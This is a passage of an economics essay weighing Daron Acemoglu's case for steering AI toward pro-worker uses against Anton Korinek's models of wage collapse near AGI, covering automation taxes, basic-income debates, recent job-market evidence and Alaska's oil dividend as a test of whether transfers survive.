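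The tax proposal draws on a 2020 study in which Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo concluded that the US tax code burdens firms that hire people much more heavily than firms that invest in algorithms to automate work. Suppose an hour of a person's work costs $20 before tax and a machine can do the same work for $22. With equal tax rates, the firm hires the person. If taxes add 25 percent to the cost of the person and 5 percent to the cost of the machine, the person costs $25 and the machine $23.10. The firm then automates, even though the machine uses more resources. Acemoglu told Stewart that the imbalance has grown much worse over the past 25 years, and worse again under the Trump administration.

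Equal taxation has a practical advantage, since no official has to decide which machines count as automation. But because it treats all machines alike, it would raise the cost of equipment that helps workers, including the better ovens that Korinek and Stiglitz argue make cooks more valuable.

### Can anyone steer?

On Conversations with Tyler in July 2026, Tyler Cowen asked Acemoglu whether a regulator would inspect each company's use of AI and approve it if it helped workers. Acemoglu said he had never argued for that and did not want it. He said change has to start with the story technologists tell about their work and with what they hope to build, and that public policy has a supporting role.

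This answer removes the need for the censor Cowen had in mind, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's own diagnosis. If firms automate to keep money that now goes to wages, a better story will not stop them. The tax and antitrust proposals address that motive more directly.

Smith raises a harder objection on Noahpinion. *Power and Progress* assumes that inventors choose from a menu of technologies, but he found no case in the book of a union or government pushing a company onto a different technological path to benefit workers. He also quotes the book's concession that taxes on automation are "currently not practical" because automation is hard to tell apart from other uses of digital technology. Acemoglu and Johnson instead suggest subsidizing technologies that raise the labor share, but no one can measure that effect before the technology exists. Smith would rather subsidize wages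 with a tax on capital income, which would give firms that can foresee the effects of their inventions a reason to favor the ones that use workers.

The examples of the dockworkers and carmakers answer part of this objection. In both cases a union changed how employers used a machine, but not which machines were invented. The law on hospital records likewise sped up the adoption of existing technology. The historical record therefore supports steering the use of technology better than it supports steering invention.

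How a tool is used may matter more than the technology behind it, as two phone-based tools illustrate. Empowerment Companion gives cleaners, many of them with disabilities, prompts for each task, advice on stubborn stains and a check of the finished work. Amazon uses the Amazon Flex app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two tools use much the same technology, but they consider only the first potentially pro-worker and attribute the difference to intention. They concede that employers might one day find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion to control workers. A union or a law on workplace surveillance might prevent that, but a subsidy for a type of software cannot, so steering depends on the countervailing power that *Power and Progress* describes.

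### The case against a basic income

Acemoglu and Johnson's preference for work over transfers is clearest in their opposition to a universal basic income (UBI). In a review of *Power and Progress*, Michael Roberts notes that the book firmly rejects a UBI as compensation for technological unemployment. Roberts thinks the book is too timid and would put technology under common ownership.

The fullest statement of the objections is Acemoglu's 2019 essay, *Why Universal Basic Income might not be the answer*. He calculated that paying every American $1,000 a month would cost about $4 trillion a year, close to the entire federal budget in 2018. Unless the government gutted other programs, it would have to double its tax revenue.

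Michael Howard, in *UBI*, replies that this is the gross cost. If someone receives $12,000 a year and pays $12,000 more in tax, the payment adds to the gross cost but not to the net cost. Howard thinks the net cost could be a sixth of the gross, or roughly $670 billion. The same correction applies to Korinek and Juelfs's estimate that such a payment would use up almost all federal revenue. Howard is right about the accounting, but even with a low net cost, the government would still have to raise tax rates to recover the money, and higher rates discourage work.

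Acemoglu's alternative has a similar difficulty. He favors a guaranteed income that tops people up to $1,000 a month and pays nothing to those who earn more. Someone who earns $600 would receive $400, but if she earned $800 she would receive only $200 and be no better off. He acknowledged this problem in a 2021 debate with Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, who published the debate as *Is Universal Basic Income a good idea?* (Varoufakis 2021). He proposes subsidizing earnings around the point where benefits run out.

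He still thinks a universal payment wastes money on people who don't need it. In the debate, he argued that the money a UBI would give people with above-average incomes could instead help guarantee every adult $2,000 a month. That makes his version of the safety net more generous to the poor than the UBI he was criticizing. He also wants universal health care, better unemployment insurance and retraining, higher minimum wages, lower payroll taxes and a larger earned income tax credit, which tops up the pay of low earners.

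His deeper objection is that UBI addresses the wrong problem. He thinks the economy lacks good jobs, with decent pay, security and a sense of purpose, rather than jobs in general. He calls paying people for being left behind "defeatist". He compares UBI to the "bread and circuses" that Roman emperors used to keep the public quiet, and contrasts it with the modern welfare state, which citizens won by making demands.

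Robeyns (2019), in *How to debate universal basic income*, argues, as Korinek and Juelfs do, that people with a basic income can refuse bad jobs. She also thinks Acemoglu assumes that holding any job is good in itself. Howard adds that the earned income tax credit goes only to people who accept work, so it can help employers keep wages low. Acemoglu had anticipated this by pairing the credit with a higher minimum wage, though Howard notes that firms can escape minimum wages by classifying their workers as contractors.

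Robeyns thinks it is impossible to predict whether a basic income would make people politically passive. Howard is more confident, citing trials in Canada, Namibia and India in which recipients took control of their lives and invested the money. But those trials were in economies that still needed most people's work, so they are weak evidence about a society in which a small minority produces nearly everything.

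Varoufakis agrees with some of this criticism. He would oppose a UBI that replaced the safety net or drew on ordinary taxes. Like Sam Altman, he would have large companies give shares to a public fund that pays everyone a dividend. He would have them contribute perhaps 10 percent of their shares and have the central bank top up the dividend with new money. He argues that the public has earned the shares because its taxes pay for research and its searches and reviews help build the companies' capital. Acemoglu replied that if there is a good reason to tax profits, the government should do so and spend the revenue wherever it does the most good. His reply addresses the dividend as a way of raising money, but not Varoufakis's other aim of changing who owns the companies.

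Acemoglu has since moved slightly toward shared ownership. In the April 2026 interview, Autor proposed giving every child an endowment of shares with voting rights, and Acemoglu called it "a nice addition to a functioning labor market". He still opposed any scheme, whether it pays an income or a dividend, that supports millions of people without work. He said it would harm their mental health and create a "horrible two-tier society" in which everyone knows that a few people like Elon Musk produce the wealth and the rest live off it. Stewart objected that America already has two tiers. Autor said that Norway's citizens jointly own an enormous oil fund and are doing fine, and Acemoglu replied that Norwegians are also working.

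According to The Singju Post's transcript, he also told Stewart that if AI hit every occupation at once, displaced workers would have nowhere to go. He does not expect this soon, but he would not put the chance of it happening within five years at zero. He had already addressed such a case in his 2019 essay, where he said he would take a UBI if the only alternative were mass impoverishment.

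## Will human work keep its value, and would transfers last without it?

Acemoglu treats a world in which displaced workers have no other work to move into as a remote possibility, but Korinek has modeled it. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) ask what happens to wages as AI approaches AGI. They define AGI as the ability to perform every task that humans can perform, which is a lower bar than the one Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson set.

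### Why wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh divide work into very small tasks. Teaching an economics class, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides, producing speech and reading students' faces. They rank these tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Walking over rough ground ranks well above arithmetic, although people find it easy. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially as computing improves.

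Dividing work so finely weakens Acemoglu's main reason for hope, that new tasks will keep people employed. Korinek and Suh agree that innovation creates new jobs but argue that those jobs only recombine old tasks. Prompt engineering, the work of writing instructions for AI models, consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the output and judging it, all of which people did before AI models existed. If machines can do every small task, they can also do jobs that nobody has invented yet.

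Until then, wages depend on how scarce labor is. Production needs every task, so workers earn more than equivalent machines as long as labor is the bottleneck. Automating another task puts plentiful machines to use, which raises output and tends to raise wages. It also pushes workers into the remaining tasks, which makes labor less scarce. The gain in output affects wages more at first, but the crowding eventually outweighs it. Labor stops being scarce when the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is capital and L is labor. After that, a worker earns only what an equivalent machine earns.

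One of Korinek and Suh's illustrations has ten units of capital for each unit of labor, and tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. If A is the automated share and labor is 1, their equations become:

output = (A^5/K^4 + (1−A)^5)^(−1/4)

wage = (output × (1−A))^5

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wages | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 percent | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 0 |
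| 80 percent | 7.3 | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| 90 percent | 11.0 | 1.6 | 9.4 |
| 91 percent or more | 11 | 1 | 10 |

Wages rise more than sixfold and then fall by about 85 percent. The fall ends while 9 percent of tasks are still exclusive to people. Rising wages are therefore not evidence against a coming collapse.

### The race between automation and investment

The table keeps the number of machines fixed. In practice, high returns would lead owners to build more, which would make labor scarce again. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation.

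If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, some will always be left for people. Wages can then rise forever, but only if automation is slow enough. With the numbers Korinek and Suh chose, capital can grow by 18 percent a year in the long run. Wages grow by 2 percent a year if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 percent a year, and by 18 percent, the fastest possible rate, if it shrinks by 9 percent. If the share shrinks by more than 18 percent a year, wages eventually collapse.

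If human tasks have a maximum complexity, perhaps because the brain's computing power is finite, machines will eventually do all of them. Wages then collapse no matter how much people save and invest.

Korinek and Suh simulated four futures:

- Business as usual: wages and output both grow by about 2 percent a year.
- AGI in 20 years: wages rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything.
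- AGI in five years: wages collapse after about three years.
- A burst of automation that leaves many hard tasks to people: wages collapse early, then start to recover around the ninth year as investment catches up.

*Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023), an essay in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, presented the first three futures to policymakers. Wages rise at first in all three, but plummet as AGI nears in the second and third. The fastest future would bring AGI by the end of 2028. Korinek gave each a probability of more than 10 percent and advised governments to prepare for all three, as an investor spreads money across assets.

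The results depend on what else the model includes. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labor stops being scarce after 25. When they instead let AI automate research, faster progress can raise wages again after a collapse. They think both forces are plausible but have not combined them in one model.

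Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, or slow automation. In the 20-year scenario, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would start holding automation back in year 14, and wages would keep growing. The lost output would be small at first but eventually approach everything the economy could have produced, which is why Korinek and Stiglitz would shift from steering to redistribution as labor loses its value.

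### Acemoglu's smaller numbers

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper he wrote in 2024, estimated AI's effect over ten years with a short formula:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

MIT Sloan reports that he expected AI to perform only about 5 percent of tasks profitably within the decade. An average saving of about 13 percent on those tasks gives roughly the maximum productivity gain Acemoglu found, 0.66 percent over the whole ten years. His estimate for gross domestic product (GDP) was somewhat higher, at 1.1 to 1.6 percent, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

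The result depends heavily on the two inputs. If AI could do 30 percent of tasks and save 40 percent on each, the same formula would give 12 percent. The formula is an approximation that works best for small changes, so it cannot rule out the economy that Korinek and Suh describe.

In July 2026, Acemoglu said on *Conversations with Tyler* that he would revise his numbers up, "but not radically". AI models had improved faster than he expected, but the applications that would bring them into ordinary firms had developed slowly. He said it would be a game-changer if AI agents, which carry out multistep work on their own, gave small and medium-sized firms ready-made applications within two or three years. A month later, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same* that Acemoglu saw little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding.

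In February 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues wrote that they were "skeptical that AGI is anywhere close to imminent". But they agree with Korinek about what would follow if it came. They write that a tool that let anyone do anything without expertise would reduce or eliminate the scarcity value of labor, and they cite Korinek among those who have studied the resulting problems. They also observe that firms expecting AGI within a few years have little reason to invest in pro-worker tools, so that expectation could itself push technology toward automation.

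### Three scenarios for 2030

The September 2026 scenarios by Korinek, Charles Jones and others cover both views. In the modest scenario, US GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. It is 8.3 percent higher in the middle scenario and 32 percent higher in the extreme one. Korinek and his coauthors assign no probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 US adults, and the median answers produced results close to the middle scenario.

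In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive jobs, such as software engineering, are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, but wages in all other jobs, such as electrical work, are 34 percent higher.

This is much milder than the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, partly because the scenarios leave out rapid progress in robotics and some of the ways AI research could speed up automation. They also assume that a displaced worker who finds a job in another field immediately earns the going wage there, which probably makes the change look easier than it would be.

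### What the newest evidence supports

Evidence on what AI can do favors Korinek. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and looks for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, most of them in software.

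This weakens the case that AGI is far off, but it doesn't settle whether firms can do without workers. A model that succeeds half the time falls far short of the reliability that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson think it would need to replace an expert.

So far, evidence on jobs better fits Acemoglu's expectation of slow change. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey to study the summer of 2026. They found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change the result.

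Some occupations show signs of trouble. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) analyzed records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. After accounting for shocks that hit whole firms, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent in relative terms, while employment of experienced workers had held steady. The declines were concentrated in jobs where AI automates work rather than assists with it, which supports Acemoglu's claim that the type of technology matters.

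The two studies can both be right, because young people who cannot get work in exposed occupations may find it elsewhere. Economies have absorbed automation this way before, but Korinek forecasts that they will eventually be unable to. Neither study can test that forecast yet, because almost all of the divergence in the September scenarios comes after 2027, and wages in Korinek and Suh's model hold up until automation is far advanced.

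A better test is how long people keep doing new kinds of work. Autor and his co-authors already track new job titles, and researchers could measure how soon AI takes over the work each one describes. Acemoglu is right if people keep new jobs for decades, as they did in the twentieth century. If AI learns new work faster than people can train for it, the case for relying on new tasks fails. Economic growth is another test, because Korinek and Suh expect wages to collapse while output grows rapidly. A fall in wages without rapid growth would suggest some other cause.

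### Could workers without leverage defend their transfers?

If wages did collapse, there would be enough money to compensate workers. In the table above, going from 80 percent automation to 91 percent cuts wages from 6.6 to 1 and raises owners' income from 0.7 to 10. The government could restore wages by taking 56 percent of owners' income, leaving them 4.4. Even if a quarter of the tax were lost before it reached workers, the government could restore wages and leave owners about 2.5, more than three times their earlier income. Korinek argues more generally in his IMF essay that it should be possible to compensate workers, because the substitution of machines for labor causes both the boom in output and the fall in wages.

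Both pairs doubt that politics would deliver this. Korinek and Stiglitz want to steer technology partly because they think large transfers may be hard to sustain. Stiglitz has since become more worried. In March 2026 he warned that "economic inequality can be reinforced into political inequality" (Gioino 2026, *Nobel laureate Joe Stiglitz says not only can AI take your job*). He said that the technology leaders who promote AI are also pushing for smaller government, which weakens the institutions that would have to help displaced workers.

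Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that he doesn't think liberal democracy could survive if 50 to 70 percent of people were jobless and felt dispensable. His doubt follows from his and Johnson's view that workers need countervailing power.

Acemoglu's earlier research explains why a promise of transfers made now might not last. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), he and James Robinson argued that nineteenth-century elites gave the poor the vote because the poor would not have believed a promise of future transfers. The elites could have broken that promise once the threat of revolution passed, but the vote was harder to take away.

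People who live on AI transfers would still have that vote, and it could help protect their income. Retirees do little paid work, yet politicians in rich countries are reluctant to cut their pensions. However, retirees can say they have earned their pensions, and younger voters expect to need pensions themselves. People who had never worked could not say they had earned their transfers, although they would be a much larger share of the electorate than retirees are.

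### Alaska's oil dividend

Korinek proposes building the institutions before people depend on them, for example with a Seed Universal Income that starts small and grows automatically. Alaska has tried something similar with its oil revenue. In 1976, its voters amended the state constitution to put part of that revenue into a permanent fund. Since 1982, the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. An ordinary law set the dividend by formula.

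Alaska followed the formula for more than three decades. Then oil prices fell, and the state, which has no income tax, ran short of money. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend, and residents received $1,022 each. The Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto in *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), ruling that the dividend depends on the legislature's yearly budget like any other spending. In 2018 voters elected Mike Dunleavy governor after he promised to restore the full amount, but the legislature mostly kept paying less than the formula amount. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as in 1982 without adjusting for inflation, although the formula would have given more than $3,000.

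This is a warning for the Seed Universal Income, because a rule that raises payments automatically lasts only as long as legislators choose to follow it. Alaskans still had jobs and votes, and they cared about the dividend, but that was not enough to protect it. The cuts also took a larger share of income from poorer residents, since $1,000 is 5% of a $20,000 income but only 0.5% of a $200,000 one. A state income tax could have spared the poor, but the legislature did not pass one.

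Some of the record is also encouraging. The constitution bars legislators from spending the fund's principal, and they have left it intact. They have reduced the dividend but never abolished it. Korinek's scheme would therefore be safer if a constitution protected the payments as well as the fund. Autor's proposal to give every child shares with voting rights has a similar advantage, because taking away property people already own is harder than leaving a payment out of next year's budget.

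Alaska is still an imperfect comparison. The dividend supplements wages, so voters could accept a smaller one to protect schools and other services. People with no other income would have more reason to resist cuts. Alaska's cuts also followed a fall in revenue, whereas an AI boom should increase it.

Better evidence would come from comparing benefits for people who have votes but little economic leverage, such as retirees and disabled people, across many countries and recessions. If those benefits hold up as well as benefits for workers, votes may be enough to protect transfers. If they hold up only where unions are strong or most recipients once worked, Acemoglu's fear is justified. A small national basic income would also show whether legislators honor an automatic increase when budgets are tight. But it could not show how the payment would fare after workers lost their leverage, because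 they still have it.
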